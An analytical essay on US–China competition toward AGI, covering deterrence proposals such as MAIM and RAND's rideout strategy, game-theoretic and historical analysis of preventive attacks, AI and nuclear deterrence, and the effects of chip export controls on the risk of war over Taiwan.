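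The first two chances could rise as AI improves. If both reached 90%, the danger would be about 16% even with the measures in place. Restraint is therefore easiest while rivals still doubt that superintelligence will be decisive, and America would need to strengthen its commitments as those doubts fade. It could use the early years to develop ways of checking promises, which would be hard to invent quickly in a crisis.

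### RAND's plans for a safer transition

Karl Mueller, who helped write RAND's critique of MAIM, later proposed an alternative with David Frelinger in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026). They think an all-out race is dangerous largely because states expect the first to reach AGI to win an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want America to avoid disaster however AI develops and to keep as many options open as possible, rather than try to win the race or slow it.

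The name recalls nuclear planning, where a force can "ride out" an attack if it can survive and still strike back, so its owner needn't fire first in a panic. Frelinger and Mueller would make America's AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons quickly. According to an anonymous critique, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), they also propose one agency to respond to new AI threats and another to gather intelligence about them, and they reject preventive attacks on AI infrastructure.

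Mazarr's own proposal, "Resilient Equilibrium", is similar but requires more of both countries. America and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and America would show restraint in using its new powers. America would also invest enough in AI to avoid falling decisively behind, and improve its intelligence about other countries' progress. Most of all, it would prepare to withstand attacks by protecting and dispersing its AI infrastructure and training the rest of society to cope when systems fail.

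Mazarr argues that MAIM inverts the lesson of the Cold War. Nuclear peace held because neither side could disarm the other by striking first, and a standing threat to strike first would undo that.

Both RAND plans work best if AI progress is gradual. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, and at different times in different fields. Because scientists will still have to test its discoveries and factories will have to make its inventions, he thinks no single moment will give one country absolute power. *Analytical Evaluation Report* objects that if AI rapidly improves itself, a country that survives the transition may only delay its defeat. Mazarr concedes that a sudden threshold could change how governments behave, though he hopes his plan would soften the effect.

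According to the critique, Frelinger and Mueller are also inconsistent. They doubt that spies can tell when a rival is close to AGI, but rely on spies to spot dangerous AI weapons. This is less inconsistent than it sounds, because a new drone or missile defence needs factories and tests that outsiders may notice, although a cyberweapon may need neither.

### What would a worried planner in Beijing see?

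Under MAIM, a Chinese official advising the leadership on whether an American AI project threatens the country would be able to see large American data centres and know roughly how to damage them. That would be reassuring in a way no promise could be, because it wouldn't depend on American good will. But the official would also know that America had similar plans for China's data centres, and would have to keep judging whether to strike. Before recommending even a small act of sabotage, the official would have to believe that America wouldn't respond with something far worse.

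Under a strategy of restraint, the planner would see speeches, published model specifications, and perhaps a new law and some chips in a third country. The chips would be the most reassuring, because somebody outside America could switch them off. A specification would offer little reassurance if the Pentagon might have a private version without the limits. The independence of American companies would probably not reassure the planner much either. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military writers treated Google DeepMind's successes at the board game Go as a sign of American state power.

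The planner would weigh all of this against the chip controls and Amodei's proposal to weaken autocracies from the inside. Patell and Guest have in mind a promise not to threaten a country's survival, but a Communist Party official would want to know whether it also covered the Party's survival.

RAND's plans might look the most threatening, even though they involve no threat to attack China's AI. Chinese planners would see America spreading out its data centres, guarding them better and hiding parts of the system. *Analytical Evaluation Report* warns that Beijing could take this as preparation for a bid to dominate. Wildeford and Delaney show why the mistake would be easy to make. They describe a strategy that would keep open the chance of a decisive American victory by fortifying AI projects, hiding their progress and threatening massive retaliation. Its early stages would look much like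 RAND's plans from outside.

The Cold War comparison also works less well here than Mazarr suggests. Fortified missile silos protected a country's ability to retaliate, but a fortified data centre may protect the project that Beijing fears will make its own missiles useless. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, a rival that wanted to stop one could do so only with missiles. Beijing would be reassured most by China's own resilience, such as nuclear submarines that American AI could not find.

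America can't fully follow both MAIM and RAND, because MAIM requires it to leave its AI projects open to sabotage and RAND requires it to protect them. Even under MAIM, it would need security to keep terrorists from stealing a dangerous model, and that security would also keep out Chinese spies. Restraint is compatible with either approach, and would be especially useful with RAND's, because Beijing would otherwise have to guess why America was tightening security.

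How much reassurance Chinese planners need depends on how fast they expect AI to advance. If they expect slow progress, American promises backed by a few visible measures may be enough, because China would have years to respond. If they expect a sudden leap, they will want evidence they can check. So far, that evidence would have to come from inspections that neither government has agreed to and from chips that America has not sent abroad.

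## Would a state attack to stop a rival's AI project?

A planner in Beijing who distrusts American promises could advise an attack. Katzke and Futerman's argument against racing and the case for showing restraint both depend partly on how likely such an attack is. No state seems to have attacked another to keep it from building AGI, so the evidence comes from theory, a few studies and the history of nuclear weapons.

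RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, asked six experts how the AGI race might affect peace. Their answers, collected in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), differed widely. Karl Mueller's chapter covers the broadest range of possible attacks, including missile strikes on data centres, chip factories and power stations, as well as cyberattacks, sabotage and the assassination of researchers. Many of these would fall well short of war, and a government might hope to carry some of them out without being caught.

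Mueller points out that an AI race leads to war only if AI gives leaders a new reason to use force and they decide that force is worth the likely consequences. Most writers on the subject focus on the reason and say much less about the decision.

### Why a deal might fail

War is wasteful, so two governments that agree on how a war would end should both prefer to settle on similar terms without fighting. James Fearon's "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995) offers several explanations for why governments sometimes fight anyway. One is that they have reasons to hide or exaggerate their strength. Another is the commitment problem, in which governments can't reach a settlement because at least one of them would have an incentive to break it later.

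Robert Powell developed the second answer in "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006). A rising state would willingly make concessions to a declining one to avoid being attacked. But it can concede only so much now and can't bind itself to keep making concessions later. If power is shifting far and fast enough, no concession today makes up for what the declining state expects to lose. Patell and Guest note that in Powell's account bargaining can collapse into war even when both sides know everything about each other.

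Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose State A is ahead in AI, and State B must decide whether to attack A's project. Each year, the two states divide a prize worth 1. B has a discount factor of 0.9, meaning it values each year's payoff at 0.9 times the same payoff a year earlier.

If B attacks, it permanently stops A's project and gets 0.4 a year forever, after subtracting its losses from fighting. The total value to B is 0.4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 4.

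If B keeps the peace, the most A can give it this year is the whole prize, worth 1. If A's project then fails, B can still threaten war, so A gives it just enough to prevent one, which is 0.4 a year. If the project succeeds, B gets nothing from then on. Let *p* be the chance, in B's view, that the project succeeds. Peace is then worth at most:

1 + (1 − *p*) × 0.9 × 4 = 1 + 3.6(1 − *p*)

This is less than 4 whenever *p* is above one in six, and B then attacks even if A offers it everything this year.

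A slower shift is less likely to lead to war. If B knew only that its prospects would be a tenth worse next year, 3.6 instead of 4, peace could be worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 3.6 = 4.24 to B. A could then offer B enough to keep the peace for at least another year.

Now suppose A has nuclear weapons and would retaliate. War leaves B with only 0.05 a year, or 0.5 in total. B's threats are also weaker, so A needs to give B only 0.05 a year if the project fails. But B can get as much as 1 this year by staying at peace, so it never attacks, even if it is certain to lose the race.

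That result assumes that losing the race is no worse than getting nothing. But B's leaders might expect to be overthrown if they lose, or fear that their country will be destroyed. If they value defeat at −0.5 a year, peace is worth 1 + 0.45(1 − *p*) − 4.5*p*, and attacking is again the better choice once *p* is above about 19%.

Deterrence fails in this last case because B's leaders think domination would be worse than nuclear war. Most of their citizens might disagree, since they could live under a foreign power or a new government but might not survive the war. A ruler who expects to lose power and perhaps be killed if B is dominated may see less difference between domination and war.

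### RAND's study of preventive attack

The most direct study of the question is *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by two RAND researchers, Burdette and Demelash (2025). RAND also published it as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the study's four main variables in his newsletter, *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025). They are the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would stand to lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway.

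The shift in power depends on how quickly AI spreads through a country's economy and armed forces. If this takes many years, as it has with most technologies, a country that falls behind may expect to catch up. If AI can rapidly improve itself and the results reach the armed forces almost at once, waiting is much more dangerous. Burdette and Demelash conclude that an attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and expect those changes to come fast and the first country's advantage to last.

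A state also has less reason to attack if the attack will probably fail. In the invented example, where defeat is worth −0.5 a year, suppose B's attack has a 50% chance of stopping the project, and a failed attack leaves the race as it was. B then attacks only if it thinks A's project is more than about 38% likely to succeed, instead of 19%. If the attack's chance of working is below about 19%, B never attacks.

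States can attack data centres, as Iran showed in March 2026 when it bombed Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its war with the United States. But damaging a few buildings is much easier than stopping a great power's AI industry, which has hundreds of possible targets. Mazarr also doubts that a government would have good enough intelligence about its rival's progress to justify starting a war.

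An attacker risks retaliation and the possibility that a limited strike grows into a general war. To make attacks less attractive, Burdette and Demelash suggest spreading AI work over many well-protected data centres, with spare capacity in case some are lost. Mueller warns that this is expensive, and that protecting most of an AI industry may achieve little if the attacker can choose to hit the weakest part. A low chance of success also doesn't deter an attacker who has little to lose by trying. Launching missiles at a nuclear power would be extremely risky, but a cyberattack might carry very little risk, and its victim might not be able to prove who did it.

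The last variable is what leaders expect a stronger rival to do. They have much less reason to attack if they think it will leave them alone. If they expect it to invade or make intolerable demands, they may prefer to fight while they still can. The restraint measures that Patell and Guest propose could help here.

Burdette and Demelash considered three scenarios and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. According to a passage Clark quotes, leaders might gamble on war if they believed that AGI would permanently leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction, that force could prevent this, and that they could avoid a general war that would have the same result. Few governments are likely to hold all three beliefs at once, which may be why the probability is low.

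Burdette and Demelash also think, more surprisingly, that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A state that already has AGI knows that the technology works and what it is worth, while a state that only fears AGI has to guess. The state with AGI may also have new weapons that make an attack easier. Most of the argument among longtermists has been about the other case, in which China attacks an American project because it is losing the race.

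Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has written that in some circumstances the United States should consider military strikes on the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI system, including strikes before China has AGI. Even if America won the race, it might have to choose between attacking China and letting it catch up. The RAND finding suggests that the danger could increase just after a victory, which supporters of a lead tend to treat as the end of the dangerous period.

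"Low" is a judgement based on scenarios, and nobody has the data to turn it into a reliable percentage. Estimates of the likelihood of preventive conflict vary widely, and Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end. People disagree partly because they mean different things by an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage dangerous projects, and secret sabotage is much more likely than open war.

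China might also have good reasons not to attack. Mueller suggests that Beijing could let America take the lead, then steal its results and try to put them to better use. In that case, it would want American laboratories to keep working. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty can make leaders fear the worst, but it can also discourage them from taking a huge risk over a danger whose size and timing are unclear.

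Clark noted that if leaders who believe in powerful AI are more likely to attack, people who work on AI policy could make war more likely by explaining it to them. But leaving governments ignorant of something so important seems crazy, as Clark acknowledges, and they will probably find out anyway. What people tell them still matters. Warning that AI may escape its makers' control gives every government a reason for caution, while telling them that the first country to build it will rule the world gives the others a reason to attack.

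### What governments did about nuclear weapons

Governments faced a similar choice when their rivals were building nuclear weapons. They considered attacking more often than they did it.

Some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could build a large nuclear arsenal. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war to compel peace, and the Truman administration disowned the idea. A few days later the air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its Air War College, after he told a reporter he could destroy the Soviet atomic bomb sites in a week if ordered to.

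NSC-68, the government's main strategy paper of the early Cold War, had rejected preventive war that spring. Officials thought an atomic attack would badly hurt the Soviet Union but would not make it surrender or stop its army from taking most of Europe and Asia. They also thought many Americans would find a surprise attack morally repugnant.

The idea of preventive war came back when the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device. In September 1953 President Eisenhower wrote privately that America might have to consider whether its duty to future generations required it to start a war at the best moment. Longtermists should find that memo uncomfortable, because in it Eisenhower treats concern for people not yet born as a possible reason for nuclear war. He did not act on it, and by the end of 1954 his administration had formally rejected preventive war.

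The Kennedy and Johnson administrations considered attacking China, a much weaker country, over its nuclear programme. In 1963 Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, sound out Nikita Khrushchev about joint action to limit the programme, but Khrushchev was not interested. American officials studied air strikes, sabotage by agents inside China, and dropping in commandos from Taiwan.

A State Department study in 1964 concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify an attack. Even a successful strike would probably only buy time, and the Americans couldn't be sure they had found all the important sites. That September, Johnson and his senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation, though they left open a strike if war broke out for some other reason. China tested its bomb the next month, using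 enriched uranium instead of the plutonium American analysts had expected.

Israel made the opposite choice in June 1981, when its aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad. Prime Minister Menachem Begin thought an Iraqi bomb would threaten Israel's survival. The reactor was a single, visible target, and it was not yet running, so bombing it would not spread much radioactive material. Iraq had no nuclear weapons and was at war with Iran, so it could do little to retaliate. The UN Security Council, including the United States, condemned the attack.

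The raid destroyed the reactor, but it may not have delayed an Iraqi bomb. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that Iraq had not firmly committed to building one, and that the attack led Saddam Hussein to start a larger, secret programme. That programme lasted until the Gulf War of 1991. Others think Iraq would have built a bomb sooner with the reactor, and we can't know for certain which view is right.

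RAND's variables fit these decisions fairly well. Israel saw a threat to its survival and had a way to destroy the reactor without heavy losses. In 1964, the United States thought it could live with the threat and that an attack might not work. In 1950, it had feared the Soviet Union much more, but expected an attack to start a long war that it might not win. Moral objections also influenced the decisions, at least in Washington.

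A decision today about whether to attack a Chinese or American AI project would look more like the cases in which America held back. Both countries have nuclear weapons, whereas China had none when American officials considered attacking it. Their AI industries are also spread out, and neither country can tell exactly how close the other is to AGI. China's uranium surprised American analysts even though they had photographs of large nuclear plants, and the crucial advance in AI might be harder to detect because it could be a few pages of code.

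But the motive to attack could be stronger with AI. The Soviet and Chinese bombs threatened to take away America's freedom to attack, but they didn't put America at anyone's mercy. Governments may fear that a rival's superintelligence would leave them at that rival's mercy. If so, their long record of tolerating rivals' bombs is only moderately reassuring, because a rival becoming safer from attack is a smaller loss than the one they may expect from superintelligence.

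### Could AI undo nuclear deterrence?

How much a country loses by coming second in AI depends largely on whether its nuclear weapons would still protect it. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to defeat nuclear deterrents with sabotage drones and vast numbers of interceptors. Fearon, whose 1995 article explained the commitment problem, thinks this is very unlikely.

Fearon argues that nuclear weapons let a country destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. Before 1945, a determined great power could have overrun a country with an economy as tiny as North Korea's. Today, North Korea's nuclear weapons make invading it extremely dangerous, even for a country with thousands more warheads. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids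 by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can win even if it is weaker. By this reasoning, an AI-driven economic boom would not allow America to conquer China.

To escape this situation, a country would have to destroy nearly all its enemy's nuclear weapons at once or stop nearly all of them from arriving. Fearon thinks both are too complicated to rely on. A disarming attack would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of warheads, and hit them all at about the same time. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work as planned. Nobody could rehearse the operation under real conditions, so even a superintelligence couldn't give the country's leaders a trustworthy estimate of the odds.

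The defender can also make an attack harder by building decoys, choosing missile routes at random, and keeping its command systems off any network. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, Fearon notes, China could put missile submarines in Qinghai Lake and America could put them in Lake Superior. A perfect missile shield would encourage enemies to smuggle small bombs into the country or hide them near its ports. Fearon's defences would fail if AI could also control people's minds, but nuclear weapons might be a fairly minor concern by then.

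Supporters of Aschenbrenner's view can reply that Fearon underestimates what a century of progress in a few years could produce. A planner in 1920 would not have guessed how satellites could track missile launchers. Fearon anticipates this objection and answers that if people may imagine any power that the laws of physics allow, nobody can plan for anything, and racing for AGI would make little sense because no government could be trusted with it.

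That is a fair complaint about the debate, but it doesn't show that a disarming attack is impossible. Fearon's strongest point is that the attacker must deal with almost every warhead, while the defender only has to save a few. The case is weakest on timing, because submarines and new missiles take years to build and an intelligence explosion might give an attacker new methods in months. Some of Fearon's remedies, such as decoys or smuggled bombs, would be quicker, but they would also make an accident or a panic more likely. Patell and Guest are closer to Fearon's view. They think a decisive advantage would require meeting many demanding technical conditions, and that it is far from clear this can happen.

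A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, takes the opposite view. It says AGI's first-mover advantage is so large that mutual assured destruction no longer holds, which gives each side an incentive to launch an unsafe AGI before the other does. This follows if the advantage is that large. But the commentary assumes the loser could no longer destroy the winner's cities, which is the point Fearon and Aschenbrenner disagree about, so it doesn't help settle their dispute.

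If Fearon is right, and governments believe him, war looks much less likely. In the invented example, B would still have the means to resist domination, so it would have no reason to value defeat at −0.5 a year and would go back to never attacking. But governments may not believe him, and Mueller stresses that stability depends more on what leaders believe about AI than on what it can do.

Fearon doubts that leaders would launch a planned first strike just because AI had improved their chances. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. Rendall and colleagues agree that unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack. They add that a weaker country might let machines decide when to launch its missiles, and point to the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. Automating retaliation makes a disarming attack less tempting,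 but it leaves people fewer chances to catch a false alarm.

### Would faster progress be safer?

If fear and confusion are the problem, getting through the uncertain period quickly might help. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, argues for this in the RAND volume. She thinks the most dangerous time is before AGI, when governments know that something important is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are. America and the Soviet Union were similarly unsure of each other between 1945 and 1962, and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

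Kreps also expects AGI to help keep the peace. Governments could use it to simulate how a rival might interpret a blockade, or what sanctions would do to both economies. If rivals based their simulations on shared assumptions, they might at least agree on which moves were likely to lead to war. For this to work, they must be able to see a moderate amount of each other's progress. Kreps assumes they can, for example from published test results and the size of data centres, but admits that a state could put itself at a disadvantage by opening up while its rival stays secretive.

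Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, thinks speed is a large part of the danger. In 2025 he predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Kreps expected AGI to take 15 to 30 years. They are therefore giving different advice for different timelines. Getting AGI five years sooner might be sensible if it is 30 years away, but if it is two years away, hurrying could save at most two years.

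Brundage says competition is already making companies less careful. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind each have safety policies that let them relax safeguards if other companies do. Companies used to hold some finished models back for many months, but by 2025 they often gave outside testers only days or weeks. Brundage accepts that testing has become more efficient, but thinks this explains only part of the change, because companies keep releasing models with faults they could have found beforehand.

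Brundage fears that governments will behave the same way once AI matters more to their armed forces. One result could be a "flash war", in which automated systems respond to each other too fast for people to stop the fighting. The term comes from the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. A state might also attack a rival that seemed close to neutralising the attacker's nuclear deterrent. America and the Soviet Union had years to develop hotlines, arms talks and a shared understanding of deterrence, but with AI the situation could change in weeks or months.

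Kreps is right that misunderstanding causes crises, and Brundage also wants governments to know more about each other's AI. But most of the benefits Kreps describes come from openness, which is a separate policy from speed. A government racing to build AGI has good reason to hide its progress. Faster progress also shifts power more each year, and Burdette and Demelash list rapid change among the factors that make an attack more likely.

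Powell's argument raises a further difficulty for Kreps. Clear information prevents wars that start from a mistake, but the commitment problem doesn't depend on a mistake. In the invented example, B hesitates when it thinks A has a 10% chance of success and attacks when it thinks the chance is 50%. Better information could raise or lower B's estimate. If A were about to gain an overwhelming advantage, showing B the evidence would make an attack more likely, unless A could also show that it couldn't use the advantage against B.

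Shared dangers may give both sides another reason to hold back. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, extends a game-theory model of the race to include risks that build up over time, such as misuse and AI with the wrong aims. Root finds that these risks could create conditions for the two sides to cooperate on preventing AGI's spread. The openness Kreps describes would be most useful here, because a government that sees its rival's AI misbehaving learns something about the danger from its own AI.

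## Do chip export controls make war over Taiwan more likely?

China would struggle to destroy hundreds of American data centres, but most of the AI chips inside them come from Taiwan, about 100 miles off the Chinese coast. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest contract chipmaker, makes Nvidia's AI chips mainly there. China claims the island and has never ruled out taking it by force. America sells Taiwan weapons but doesn't promise to defend it. A war between America and China is more likely to start there than almost anywhere else, so even a small effect of chip policy on the probability of war would matter to longtermists.

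### What the rules bar, and how they changed

The rules of October 2022 required a licence to sell China any chip that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed at which it could exchange data with other chips. Washington would normally refuse the licence. The rules also covered machines for making advanced chips, and stopped Americans from helping Chinese factories that made such chips.

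Nvidia slowed the connections on its best chips to meet the limits and kept selling them to China. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on one of these slower versions, the H800. A year after setting the limits, Washington dropped the one on data exchange and tightened the ones on processing power, which then covered the H800. Nvidia then designed a much weaker chip for China, the H20.

The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer in return for 15% of the revenue. After a summit with Xi Jinping later that year, Donald Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's processing power by the measure the rules use. In January 2026 the government began considering H200 applications one by one and put a 25% tariff on the chips as they passed through America from Taiwan to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops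 shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The head of the export control office pressed staff to approve sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

Beijing then restricted imports of the chips. The first deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent only in August, and each company had to keep most of its allowance outside mainland China, as James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. By November, several big internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, while about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission. That month, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s but did not explain why.

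The United States was also tightening its rules again. Chinese companies had been renting computing power from data centres abroad, which the old rules largely allowed. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is roughly 760 H200s, converted from the government's units given in the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries from which chips might reach China, with an exception for American companies.

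Congress may go further. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed in early December to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill. The bills would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips (a generation ahead of the H200) to China for at least 18 months, require companies to track exported chips, and press the Netherlands and Japan to restrict more chipmaking machines. Congress had not passed the package by 4 December.

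### How controls could make war more likely

Some people think Taiwan's chip factories, often called its "silicon shield", protect it because China would badly damage its own economy by wrecking them. In 2021 the strategists Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's factories if China invaded. Such a threat works only if China needs what the factories make. The technology analyst Ben Thompson therefore argued in 2025 that America should let Chinese companies buy chips from TSMC and instead restrict their access to chipmaking machines. CSET gave similar advice early on.

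The controls weaken this shield, but probably not by much. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cut China's output by nearly 17% in the first year, against about 7% for America's. War would interrupt most of China's trade with rich countries and its supply of chips for phones and cars, so the existing ban on the best AI chips removes only a small part of what China would lose. China is also deliberately reducing its dependence, as its treatment of the H200 shows. But the November rule may weaken the shield further, because it gives TSMC fewer ways to prove that an advanced chip it makes for an unapproved designer isn't meant for AI data centres.

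More worryingly, China might attack Taiwan to deprive the West of chips. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that if Beijing believed American companies were nearing AGI with chips from Taiwan, it might act against the island even if it wouldn't otherwise have considered doing so. Aschenbrenner's comparison of Taiwan to a Berlin full of uranium reflects a similar fear.

Export controls add to this motive by making the losses less equal. Suppose that, before the controls, America would have lost 10 invented units and China 8 if TSMC's factories were destroyed, and that the controls have already deprived China of 3 of its 8. America would still lose 10, but China would now lose only 5. A government that wants its people to be prosperous still has no reason to destroy the factories, but one that thinks its survival depends on not falling behind may care mainly about the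 gap between the two losses, which has grown from 2 to 5.

Attacking TSMC, however, would be a slow way to stop an AI project. America would keep the chips already in its data centres, and it has far more of them than China. If superintelligence were six months away, losing access to new chips might come too late to matter. If it were ten years away, America would have time to build factories elsewhere, and TSMC is already making advanced chips in Arizona. Beijing would have the strongest motive to attack if it expected the contest to be decided in perhaps two to five years, which is roughly when many people in the industry expect it to be decided.

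Trade is supposed to restrain both sides, and Clare worried in 2022 that the controls would weaken that restraint. In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), the political scientist Dale Copeland argues that trade discourages a country from fighting while it expects the trade to continue, but that a dependent country that expects to be cut off may fight before it gets weaker. By this reasoning, the dangerous time is when China still needs foreign chips but no longer expects to be able to buy them.

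Beijing also sees the controls as part of an effort to hold China down. Xi said in March 2023 that Western countries led by America were pursuing "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. In July 2026 Beijing condemned the chip bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). American officials have made the controls sound more threatening than necessary. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of the November rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), calls ordinary AI chips "super intelligence" chips. A Chinese official who reads that could reasonably conclude that America is trying to keep superintelligence for itself.

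So far, though, China has mostly answered chip controls with economic measures. Washington tightened the rules in December 2024, and the next day Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to America. It has used its control over rare earths in the same way. Its large military exercises around Taiwan have followed political events, such as Nancy Pelosi's visit in August 2022 and the inauguration of Taiwan's president in May 2024.

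China's claim to Taiwan is also much older than the chip industry. China shelled islands held by Taiwan's government in 1954 and 1958, decades before TSMC was founded in 1987. According to the Chinese account in Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026), Xi urged Trump to do the right thing on Taiwan when they met in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said America does not support the island's independence. Beijing seems to care mainly about sovereignty and American support for Taiwan, so chip policy probably has little influence on its decisions for now. That could change if Chinese leaders came to think that AGI was close and would be decisive.

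### The oil embargo of 1941

Critics of the controls often compare them to America's oil embargo on Japan. Japan had been fighting in China since 1937 and bought most of its oil from the United States. When Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, Franklin Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in America. Roosevelt seems to have meant to let some oil through under licence, but officials refused to release the money to pay for it, and the freeze became a full embargo. Britain and the Dutch government in exile cut off supplies too. Japan had enough oil for perhaps two years, and less if it fought a major naval war. In December it attacked Pearl Harbor and began its campaign to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies.

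The episode is good evidence that economic pressure can provoke the war it was meant to prevent. Japan's leaders knew America was far stronger and doubted they could win a long war. They attacked anyway, because they expected to grow weaker every month they waited, and because America's terms for lifting the embargo included leaving China. The episode also shows that officials who handle licences can make a policy much harsher than the president intended, and the present controls depend on thousands of licensing decisions.

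Chips differ from oil in ways that weaken the comparison. Warships need a steady supply of oil, but chips that China bought in 2024 still work. Most weapons also run on older chips, which China can make itself. Japan would have taken all the oil it could get, whereas Beijing has left hundreds of thousands of powerful American chips in a warehouse.

In 1941, Japan could also hope to pump the oil it captured. Even if China captured TSMC's factories undamaged, it couldn't run them for long without Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals and American software, so conquering Taiwan would not solve its chip shortage. China's wish to keep chips from the West has no close equivalent in 1941 either, because Japan wanted the oil for itself. Neither side had nuclear weapons at the time.

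The comparison with Japan in 1941 would be stronger if Chinese leaders decided that AI would soon determine military power. Like Japan's leaders, they would then have reason to act quickly, because they would expect to fall further behind each month. The 1941 case is therefore a better guide to how controls might work in a crisis over AGI than to how they work today.

### How controls could make war less likely

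American officials justified the controls partly by saying that China's armed forces would use advanced chips to design nuclear weapons and improve military AI. If the controls slow that work, Beijing may be less confident of winning a war over Taiwan. The Cairo Review replies that all the Chinese companies building the most advanced AI are civilian, with little or no connection to the military. This objection is weak because an army can adopt models that a civilian company has built. A better objection is that an army that needs a few hundred chips can probably get them despite the controls, while a company that needs 100,000 has much more trouble. Reuters found in 2024 that Chinese military bodies had bought small batches of banned Nvidia chips. The controls may therefore slow China's AI industry more than its preparations for war.

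Controls might also help keep the peace by preserving a clear American lead, as Amodei and Clare have suggested. In a war over Taiwan, China would probably be the one to attack, and an American lead could discourage it by lowering its chance of winning. But the lead could also make an attack more likely, because Beijing has a good reason to wait if it expects to grow stronger, and less reason if the controls convince it that its position will worsen. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

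Khan wanted to use continued chip sales as leverage, but Trump has used them more as something to offer. That works only if Beijing wants the chips and America can deliver them. Beijing's treatment of the H200 suggests that it now values independence more than the extra computing power. If Congress writes the ban on Blackwell chips into law, the ban will be more durable, but the president will be less able to relax it as part of a deal over Taiwan or AI.

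### What the controls have achieved

The best Chinese models are still only months behind the best American ones. AsiaOne's *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026) reports two official American estimates. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, said in 2025 that China was three to six months behind. In 2026 the Commerce Department put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. The estimates used different methods, so they don't show that the gap has grown. Clement Delangue, who runs the AI company Hugging Face, said in August that Chinese models might be in the lead by the end of this year or next. American companies still had the strongest models in early December.

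Nobody knows how much of that gap is due to the controls. American companies also have more money and started earlier. Chinese developers have partly made up for scarce chips with more efficient methods, and American officials accuse several of them of copying American models through distillation.

Smuggling makes the effect of the controls harder to judge. The Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the rules.

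China's own chipmakers are growing, but from a low base. An American official told Congress in 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg later reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. About the same number of H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, and each is somewhat more powerful, so Beijing was holding back more computing power than Huawei's main AI chip was due to provide that year. James reports that domestic chips now dominate the Chinese market. But that market is smaller than it would be if Chinese companies could buy freely, and they still want more computing power than they can get.

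Huawei's AI chips, China's alternative to Nvidia's, have relied partly on Taiwan. CSIS reported in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million of the main components for these chips, after an intermediary hid that Huawei was the customer.

This shortage could matter more than the gap in quality between models, because a country needs chips to run AI as well as to train it. If two countries have equally good models but one has five times as many chips, that country can run about five times as many copies to write software or do AI research. The Cairo Review reports that Jack Clark of Anthropic said DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it could get unlimited computing power. So comparing the best models probably understates the effect of the controls.

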